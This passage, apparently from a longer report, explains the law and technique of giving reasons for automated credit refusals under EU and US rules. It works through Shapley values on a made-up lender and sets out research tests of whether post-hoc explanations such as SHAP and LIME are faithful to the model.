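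The expert's proposed check would have required other people's scores, and the formula might be a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company that objects to disclosure on such grounds must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because the interests must be weighed case by case. Protecting secrets may justify withholding some information, but it should not justify withholding all of it.

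The Advocate General expected serious conflicts to be uncommon because he thought people are not entitled to the algorithm. This is probably right for short explanations of the main criteria. Conflicts are more likely when someone wants to verify an explanation, which may require access to the model, or at least the ability to run it on altered cases. A court can examine the model in confidence, but it may need to appoint an expert to help, as the Vienna court did.

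### Decisions in which a person takes part

The GDPR's duty to explain applies to solely automated decisions, so a lender might avoid it by having an officer consider each score together with other evidence. Two newer laws apply more broadly. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, even if a person makes the final choice. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data.

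| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Based on output from a listed high-risk system | Credit assessments that involve automated processing |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the processing, which may be a credit agency | The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority | The creditor |
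| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026, but its present effect is uncertain | 20 November 2026 |

Article 86, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and one that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention the system's logic. A bank could explain the system's role quite easily, for example by saying that it produced a score which an officer was free to overrule. Explaining the main elements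 is more demanding. If the score determined the decision, a letter that gives only "your score" as the main element leaves the applicant with nothing to dispute, so a court might well require the bank to say what the score was based on.

The Consumer Credit Directive gives the consumer the right to ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic of the automated processing. She can also express her view and request a review of both the credit assessment and the decision. These rights are part of a broader right to human intervention, so a person at the lender has to handle the explanation and the review. Each member state has to write the directive's rules into its own law, and the details may vary.

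Suppose an officer at the made-up lender sees the applicant's score of 600, reads her bank statements and rejects her application. If the officer really exercises judgment, the GDPR's right to information about the logic may not apply. From 20 November the national rules implementing the directive should apply, and the lender will have to explain both the scoring and the officer's part in the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for consumer credit. It could matter more to job applicants and students, because decisions about them often involve a person and fall outside the directive.

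Article 86 may also have the kind of gap that the Court closed in *SCHUFA*, because it covers only decisions taken by the deployer. If a credit agency runs the system and a bank makes the decision, the agency appears to be the deployer, so the bank's decision may not be covered. A court could close this gap as in *SCHUFA*, by treating the agency's score as a decision, but no court has yet had to decide this.

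### What the AI Omnibus postponed

The AI Act was due to take full effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, delayed this shortly before that date. As amended, *Article 113* postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. For AI in products such as machinery, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

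Two of the postponed articles bear on explanation. Article 13 requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, which includes interpreting its output correctly, guarding against over-reliance on it, and overriding it. Neither article gives the applicant any direct rights. But a bank that buys its model from a supplier may depend on Article 13 for the information it needs to explain a refusal.

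Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general timetable. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Arguably, no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. Another reading is that Article 86 depends only on the list, which already exists, and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 when they revised the other dates if they had wanted to delay it.

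Some listed systems can be exempt from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, which makes it awkward to apply Article 86 before the classification rules take effect. But systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, so it should rarely matter for credit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's otherwise detailed account of the new dates does not mention Article 86. Until a court or the European Commission settles whether Article 86 applies before then, it would be prudent for a bank to answer requests as if it did, because the bank would lose very little if it turned out not to.

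In November 2025, alongside the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR. The amendment would rewrite the article's prohibition on automated decisions as a list of permitted cases, and would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automated lending easier to justify. The right to an explanation rests on Article 15(1)(h), so relaxing Article 22 would not by itself remove it.

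### National rules and enforcement

Countries can be stricter with their own public bodies. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled (decision 2018-765 DC) that an authority that bases an administrative decision solely on an algorithm must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to them. It therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An authority could still use a machine-learned model that it had approved and kept fixed. It would have to explain that model in detail, though, and a rough surrogate seems unlikely to be enough.

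The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its rules since leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions in more circumstances, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. People must still receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The judgment in CK's case does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

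In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that assisted the investigation, explains why the deactivations counted as automated decisions. Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, without human intervention. The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money on the platform.

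The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, and the authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about how the deactivations worked (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). The fine would be the second largest under the GDPR, and Uber intends to appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). Even if a company fully explained its deactivations, it could still break the law by automating them without a valid exception.

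These cases take years. The French complaint about Uber, made on behalf of more than 170 drivers, dates from 2020. CK won a final ruling in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not rule on what the company had to tell her until more than five years later, too late to be of much use in getting a phone contract.

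## Giving reasons for a refusal of credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals of credit since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out the details. The lender must send a refused applicant an adverse action notice, which either gives the reasons or tells her how to get them, whether the decision came from a model or a loan officer. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

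In its 2022 circular, the CFPB drew on court decisions and a Senate report to explain what the duty is for. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who receive the reasons, usually as a short list in a letter, can try to improve their credit, or correct a mistake if the lender relied on bad information.

### What the lender has to write

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Stating that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a standard form therefore cannot simply tick the nearest reason if the model used something else.

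The commentary requires less detail. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. However, a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the lender must say so, even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. The notice is thus a causal explanation that doesn't have to justify the use of each factor.

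When a lender uses both a model and an officer, its reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage but an officer refuses her, the lender must give the officer's reasons. If her score falls in a grey area and an officer refuses her on further review, the lender must give reasons from both the scoring and the review.

A lender also can't meet the duty by passing on a credit bureau's explanation. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose a credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered that score (five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). Those factors explain the score, but the applicant is still entitled to the reasons for the refusal.

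The made-up lender could probably comply by writing "debt payments as a share of income" and "length of credit history". The applicant would not learn where the cut-offs are, or that she has to pass both. American law covers many more refusals than European law, but it requires less explanation of each than the European Court's standard in CK's case, which requires the lender to explain the procedure and principles actually applied.

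### Two ways to choose the principal reasons

A lender that uses two inputs can list both, but one that uses hundreds has to decide which few were the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to do it. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The other uses the average for "all applicants" instead. The lender can use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either.

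Both methods assume that each factor has a score of its own. This is true of a scorecard, the traditional kind of credit model, which awards points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. If the made-up lender dropped the last term of its formula, it would have a scorecard:

score = 600 + 60A + 40B

This scorecard would make the same decisions as the full formula, because an applicant with A = 1 and B = 1 would score exactly 700. Everyone it approves gets 60 points for debt and 40 for credit history. The refused applicant gets no points for either, so under the first method she is 60 points short on debt and 40 on history, and debt is the main reason.

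Under the second method, the lender compares her with all past applicants. Only 30% of them had low enough debt payments to earn the 60 points, so the average for debt is 18. All of them had a long enough credit history, so the average for history is 40. She is 18 points below the average on debt and 40 below it on history, so history is the main reason for the refusal. The CFPB accepts either method, so the lender could defend either answer, even with a model this simple.

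The full formula is harder because its extra 40 points depend on both inputs together, and the commentary gives no rule for dividing them. Shapley values provide one, so they look like a natural successor to the scorecard methods.

### The same calculation with Shapley values

The reference group here is the approved applicants, who all have A = 1 and B = 1 and score 740. To explain the applicant's score of 600, one switches the two inputs from the group's values to hers in both possible orders.

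| Order | Change when debt switches | Change when history switches |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 740 to 640: −100 | 640 to 600: −40 |
| History first | 660 to 600: −60 | 740 to 660: −80 |
| Average | −80 | −60 |

The Shapley values are −80 for debt and −60 for history, which add up to −140, the whole difference between 740 and 600. The calculation splits the 40 shared points equally, adding 20 to the 60 points for debt and 20 to the 40 for history.

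Now take all past applicants as the reference group. Their average score is 0.7 × 640 + 0.3 × 740 = 670. For the 30% with A = 1 and B = 1, the values are those in the table. The other 70% have A = 0 and B = 1. Their debt payments are too high as well, so switching debt to the applicant's value changes nothing, while switching history takes the score from 640 to 600 in either order. Averaging over the whole group gives:

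debt: 0.3 × (−80) + 0.7 × 0 = −24

history: 0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × (−40) = −46

These add up to −70, the difference between 670 and 600. The model, applicant and method are unchanged, but the main reason is now history instead of debt.

Both answers are correct. Most past applicants also had high debt payments, so her short credit history sets her apart from them, not her debt payments. But the lender refused those applicants too. Of the 46 points now attributed to her credit history, 28 come from comparing her with people who were also refused. That comparison explains why she scored even lower than they did, which is probably not what she wants to know. If she is asking why she was refused when others got a loan, approved applicants are the better reference group. Those who only just passed are preferable, because a comparison with the lender's best customers could highlight strengths that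 applicants don't need to qualify.

The choice of reference group has larger effects in a real model, because it can determine which four inputs out of hundreds appear in the letter. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports that some lenders compare every refused applicant with the same approved one, some pick an approved counterpart to suit the applicant, and some use a whole group of approved borrowers. A lender should choose its reference group before it sees the results, use the same one for everyone and record the reason for its choice. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparison gives the more convenient reasons.

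### Reasons without recourse

Suppose the lender uses approved applicants and lists debt first. The applicant spends a year paying down her loans and reaches 660, but the lender refuses her again because she could reach 740 only by making both changes. The letter was accurate but did not include this information.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call this problem "reasons without recourse". They propose instead giving each feature a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. In one of their examples, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or with none, but not with one, so two of the three possible reductions work and the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so the guarantor feature scores 1. Her age scores 0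 because she can't change it. In the made-up lender's model, debt and history both score 0 for the refused applicant, because changing only one of them isn't enough for approval.

To see how common the problem is, Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and explained each refusal by listing up to four features. They checked whether changing any one of those features could reverse the refusal. The table gives their results for logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple model.

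| Dataset | Refused people who could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP lists at least one such feature | LIME lists at least one such feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

On the FICO data, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations contained no feature that a person could change alone to reverse the refusal. Some of these failures came from the model rather than SHAP. Of the people refused, 36.8% needed to change two or more features together and 22.2% could not reverse the decision at all, so even the best possible list would have failed 59% of them. SHAP still missed nearly half of the people it could have helped. On the German data, it missed everyone it could have helped, partly because people can change only 9 of the 36 features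 in that dataset.

One remedy is to remove the features that nobody can change, such as age, and list the highest-ranked of the rest. This raised the share of SHAP explanations with at least one useful feature from zero to 34.9% on the German data, but only from 22.7% to 29.7% on the FICO data. Even when an applicant can change a feature, doing so may still not make enough difference to the decision.

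Even a useful feature can mislead someone who doesn't know how far to change it, or in which direction. In a more detailed version of the third dataset, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, rejected her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a fall of at least 581. Regulation B allows a lender to give the reason simply as "income", which most people would reasonably take to mean that they needed to earn more.

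Researchers trained these models on public data, and a careful lender would probably not use one that gives people better scores for earning less. The broader result doesn't depend on such oddities. The standard explanations still often failed to list anything that would work when the model was a logistic regression, in which each input always moves the score in the same direction.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could replace SHAP and LIME with responsiveness scores, and withhold explanations from people whose refusal can't be reversed. The first suggestion conflicts with the commentary, which doesn't let a lender omit a principal reason just because the applicant can do nothing about it. The second would deny people the reasons they are legally entitled to, when they may most need to look for an error or challenge the rule. The scores would be more useful as an addition. The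 lender could list its principal reasons and then say which changes, alone or together, would have led to approval. The made-up lender could do this by adding one sentence: "You would have qualified if you had met both of these conditions."

### How well the tools find the reasons

Regulation B does not require recourse, so it would be unfair to judge explanation tools only by whether they offer it. A more basic question is whether the features they list contributed much to the refusal. The best evidence on this comes from FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, which worked with Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford's business school. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the project.

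The team used real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build models that predict default, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. It selected 3,000 applicants whose risk of default was above 10% according to one of the complex models, and treated them as refused. Five companies that sell explanation tools then named four drivers of each refusal, and the team did the same with four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

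The researchers couldn't check the answers directly because the true reasons were unknown, so they used two indirect tests. First, they looked for another applicant who closely resembled the refused one on the four named features. If the model approved that person, something other than those four features must have mattered. Second, they improved the four features and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. For comparison, they ran both tests on four features chosen at random.

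The best tools all used SHAP and listed the features that had raised the predicted risk the most. They did well on the first test. With the complex models, only 4% of the similar applicants would have been approved, compared with 33% when the researchers chose the features at random. LIME's figure was 28%, hardly better than random choice. LIME did better with the logistic regression, as expected of a method that fits a linear formula, but lenders need it less there.

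Small choices in how a lender uses SHAP also made a difference. Some tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP value and ignored whether it was positive or negative, so they could list something that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. These tools performed worse on the complex models.

The second test gave weaker results. Improving the four features that the best SHAP tools named lowered the predicted risk by about four percentage points on average, and only 13% of the refused applicants would then have been approved. That was still more than with the features named by LIME (3%) or chosen at random (2%). Blattner and Spiess point out that many applicants were far from the threshold and that no four inputs out of hundreds are likely to have much effect alone.

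The made-up lender shows how a feature can pass the first test but fail the second. It refuses everyone with A = 0, so every past applicant with the refused applicant's debt level was also refused. Debt clearly plays a large part in refusals, but reducing it would not be enough to get her the loan.

The companies also tried to find each applicant a realistic route to approval within a year. For the complex models, these routes usually required many changes, or much bigger changes than people normally make in a year. The simpler models gave better results. Blattner and Spiess think working with groups of related features would help. For example, someone who misses fewer payments will improve several inputs at once, and a test that changes one input while holding related ones fixed can miss this.

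The study supports using SHAP for adverse action notices, provided the lender implements it well. On this evidence, a lender that uses LIME to explain a complex model would have a hard time defending its notices. Lenders usually translate model inputs into standard phrases called reason codes, so separate inputs for mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late might all become "mortgage delinquency". The researchers could not test this step because the credit bureau had required them to hide many of the input names. A lender could therefore still send a vague or misleading letter after a tool had picked the right inputs. The tests also do not prove that the four features were the principal reasons, only that they were more closely connected with the refusal than the alternatives. Different tools also named different features for the same applicant, even when both performed well.

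### What has changed since 2022

In its circular, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for it to identify them, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence. A lender may not use a model that makes it impossible to give accurate reasons. In the endnote on post-hoc methods, the CFPB warned that lenders might not be able to validate such explanations for less interpretable models, but it did not say how a lender should validate an explanation or how accurate one has to be.

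The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. Lenders and applicants lost a clear official statement they could point to, but the duty remains because the circular only interpreted existing law. The Act still requires lenders to state specific reasons, and Regulation B still requires them to give the principal ones. Neither has an exception for complicated models. Lenders would also be unwise to stop validating their post-hoc explanations. The need for validation follows fairly directly from the commentary, since a lender that has never checked its explanations has no good grounds for claiming that they accurately describe the factors it scored.

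In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B itself, most notably by removing liability for disparate impact. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) also lists core changes to the rules on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and on statements that discourage people from applying, but none to the notice of reasons. The changes were due to take effect on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to challenge the changes, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs.

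A second rule, published in May 2026, concerns lenders' reports to the regulator, not their notices to applicants. A 2023 rule would have required lenders to tell the CFPB why they refused credit to small businesses. The new rule drops this requirement, along with four other items of data, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). A refused business sees only its own letter, and comparing reasons across thousands of refusals would have been one way to notice that a lender's explanations did not fit its decisions.

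### The new guidance on model risk

Banks have a further reason to understand their models: a bad one can lose them a lot of money. From 2011, the main American guidance on this was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Blattner and Spiess had cited that bulletin to support the expectation that every relationship in a lending model should have an intuitive and defensible connection with the risk of default. A model that approves people when their income falls would be hard to reconcile with that expectation.

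The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions explanation methods only briefly, as one possible way to assess whether a model's design is sound. If a bank cannot easily evaluate the theory behind a model, the Federal Reserve suggests that it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures" or to compare the model with others. This advice is meant to help a bank check that a model works, and an explanation that is good enough for that may not be good enough for a refused applicant.

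The guidance does not weaken the duty to give reasons. The agencies can still act against a bank whose poor management of model risk leads it to break the law, for example by sending inaccurate adverse action notices. ECOA also applies to lenders that are not banks, and the guidance is not addressed to them.

The guidance excludes generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots, and "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the agencies were right to stop applying a framework that did not suit these systems, but wrong not to replace it. It predicts that bank examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests these systems. The OCC says that the agencies plan to ask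 for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would therefore have little official guidance on how to check it, but would still have to tell each refused applicant which factors the model had actually used.

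## Checking whether an explanation is true of the model

Lenders in the United States and Europe owe applicants an accurate explanation, but neither the CFPB nor the Court of Justice of the European Union has said how to check a post-hoc explanation against the model. Lenders therefore have to use tests developed by researchers. The obvious first test is whether the explanation and the model give the same results, because an explanation that fails this test needs no further testing.

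### Agreement with the model

A surrogate makes predictions of its own, so a lender can run it and the model on the same applicants and compare the outputs. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define fidelity as an average over N people:

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

B is the complex model, E is the surrogate, xᵢ is the data on person i, and L measures how well the two outputs match. In the simplest version, L is 1 if the two decisions are the same and 0 if they differ, so fidelity is the share of people for whom the surrogate and the model agree.

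A high average can hide poor fidelity for a small group. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 belong to a minority:

| Group | Applicants | Agreement | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 98% | 180 |
| Minority | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 96.2% | 380 |

The surrogate is ten times as likely to be wrong about a minority applicant as about a majority one. If the model refuses all 200 mismatched minority applicants and the surrogate would approve them, the surrogate overstates the minority's approval rate by 20 percentage points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for them.

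They then measured such gaps in four public datasets. The table shows how many percentage points the worst-served group's fidelity falls below the average.

| What the model predicts | Groups | LIME on logistic regression | LIME on neural network | Decision-tree surrogate on neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 2.0 | 21.4 | 11.5 |
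| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These gaps are far from universal, but a lender can't know whether it has one without checking, and it should check majority groups as well as minorities. In the income data, LIME's fidelity to the neural network was 20.6 points lower for one sex than for the other. The sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average, which implies that it made up about two-thirds of the people. Balagopalan and colleagues narrowed LIME's gaps on three datasets by giving more weight to cases LIME had got wrong, but some gaps remained.

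SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but only because SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction. Both of the made-up applicant's SHAP explanations therefore pass a test of agreement with the model, even though they put different reasons first.

A surrogate can also match the model's decisions for the wrong reasons. The rule based only on debt payments reproduced all of the made-up lender's past decisions and would also refuse the applicant, but it leaves out her credit history. The lender would discover this omission only by changing her data.

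### Changing the inputs

If an explanation names the features that mattered, changing the other features should make little difference. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, measure this with the prediction gap:

prediction gap = average of |h(x) − h(x̃)|

Here h(x) is the probability the model predicts for a person, and x̃ is a copy of her data with a little random noise added to every feature except the few that the explanation ranks highest. A small gap between h(x) and h(x̃) suggests that the explanation is true of the model.

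The made-up lender's inputs are either 0 or 1, so one can switch the input the explanation doesn't name. If the letter names only debt, switching history moves the score from 600 to 640, a gap of 40. If it names only history, switching debt gives a gap of 60. Debt is therefore the better single reason on this measure, but the gap of 40 suggests that the letter should mention history too.

The result depends on how far one changes the data. Suppose the applicant's debt payments are 60% of her income and her credit history is one year long. A little noise won't take her past either cut-off, so her score stays at 600 and the gap is zero for any explanation, even one that wrongly gives her postcode as the reason. Larger changes would reveal the error, but they are more likely to create combinations that no real applicant has.

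One can also test the named features directly by changing them and seeing whether the output changes, as Blattner and Spiess did for refused borrowers. Their comparison with randomly chosen features is worth copying, because changing almost any four features will change the output a little. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, which is to retrain the model without the named features. But this produces a different model, which may make up for a missing feature by relying on a correlated one, so its performance is only indirect evidence about the model that made the decision.

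Dai and colleagues also looked for differences between groups, applying six explanation methods to two kinds of model on three datasets about credit, students and criminal defendants. The prediction gap differed significantly between groups in 11 of the 36 combinations. Across all their measures, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant, when about eight would be expected by chance. Eleven of the 30 concerned the number of features an explanation used, which Dai and colleagues don't consider a fault in itself, since a model may use more features for one group. The differences are probably real, but most comparisons showed no significant difference.

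### Repeating the explanation

LIME and the usual versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so they can give different explanations of the same decision. Dai and colleagues measure inconsistency by explaining one case several times and comparing the attributions:

inconsistency = average of Σ |wⱼ − w′ⱼ|

The sum runs over the features, wⱼ is feature j's attribution in the first explanation, and w′ⱼ is its attribution in a later one. If the main reason for a refusal changes from one run to the next, the lender is choosing it partly by chance. Taking more samples is a better remedy than fixing the random seed, which would make the letter reproducible but no more accurate.

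Instability is the same calculation for slightly different people. One adds noise to all of a person's data, explains the altered cases, and compares those explanations with the original explanation. This measure is harder to interpret because sometimes the explanation ought to change. For example, two applicants to the made-up lender both have high debt payments, but one has 23 months of credit history and the other has 24. Compared with approved applicants, the SHAP values are −80 for debt and −60 for history in the first case, and −100 and 0 in the second. The instability is 20 + 60 = 80 for a difference of one month, but the explanation changes only because the model has a cut-off at two years. A lender should therefore check whether the model's output jumped too.

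Stability alone is no evidence of truth either. A program that blamed every refusal on low income would be perfectly stable and consistent.

### Randomising the model's weights

That program would fail a test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's classification. The weights hold what a model has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues randomised all the weights at once, then cumulatively layer by layer, then one layer at a time with the others left intact, and compared the new maps with the original. In a second test, they trained a model on shuffled labels, which removed the real relationship between images and labels, and checked whether the maps changed.

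The explanations from some popular methods barely changed in the randomisation test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, gives guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples. This failure is easy to miss by eye because, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes, a map that traces the edges of objects looks sensible whatever the model does. That paper still uses the test on its own image classifier.

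Later work made a failed check harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result also depends on how one randomises the weights.

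A pass means even less, because a faulty tool that reversed the sign of every attribution would still pass, since its explanations would change whenever the weights did. The test is still worth running because it takes little effort and can catch a tool that ignores the model altogether. For example, one could swap the 60 and the 40 in the made-up lender's formula and see whether the tool now lists history first when it compares the applicant with approved applicants.

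### Comparing methods

Many practitioners also compare explanations from different methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, and 22 of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. Differences in the numbers themselves didn't bother them, because nearly all of them thought that numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

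Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The last column applies them, with k = 2, to the made-up applicant's two SHAP explanations, one comparing her with approved applicants and the other with all past applicants.

| Measure | Definition | Made-up applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Features in the same position in both lists, divided by k | 0 |
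| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign, divided by k | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and sign, divided by k | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | 0 |

They compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an input changes. The data covered 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On the defendants, the methods agreed fairly well about which features were in the top five and less well about their order. But there were only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. Agreement was generally worse on the German credit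 data, which has 20 features, and worse still on the news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of an image very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but two of the gradient methods produced almost uncorrelated rankings of individual pixels (0.001).

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Some preferred the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, and others preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition defeats the purpose of checking, because an accurate explanation of a strange model will look wrong. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work described an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but that is 12 of only 14 people. The other two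 said they would use a measure such as fidelity.

Agreement between explanation methods is reassuring only if the methods don't share the same fault. Developers can also train models so that different methods agree about them, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. The paper sensibly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other validation. But agreement is much weaker evidence that the explanations are true once a developer has trained for it.

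### What an attribution leaves open

Even a perfectly calculated attribution may not tell an applicant how the model's output would change if she changed an input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the reference group's average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

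The idea is easiest to see with a lender that scores people on income alone. The applicant scores 600 and the reference group averages 670, so a complete method must give income −70. Now construct two models:

1. In one model, the score rises as income increases slightly from hers. In the other, it falls.
2. Both models give the applicant herself 600.
3. Some people in the reference group have incomes far from hers. Adjust the scores at those incomes until the group's average is 670 in both models.

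The attribution is −70 in both cases, so someone who sees only that number can't tell whether earning a little more would help her. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

The proof needs some assumptions. The input must vary over a continuous range, or at least take more than a few values. The reference group must include values outside the neighbourhood of the applicant's own. And the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near her and another way elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of linear models. Under these conditions, for any rule that guesses the model's local behaviour from the attribution alone,

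specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates at which the rule correctly recognises each of the two kinds of model, such as rising and falling ones. Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

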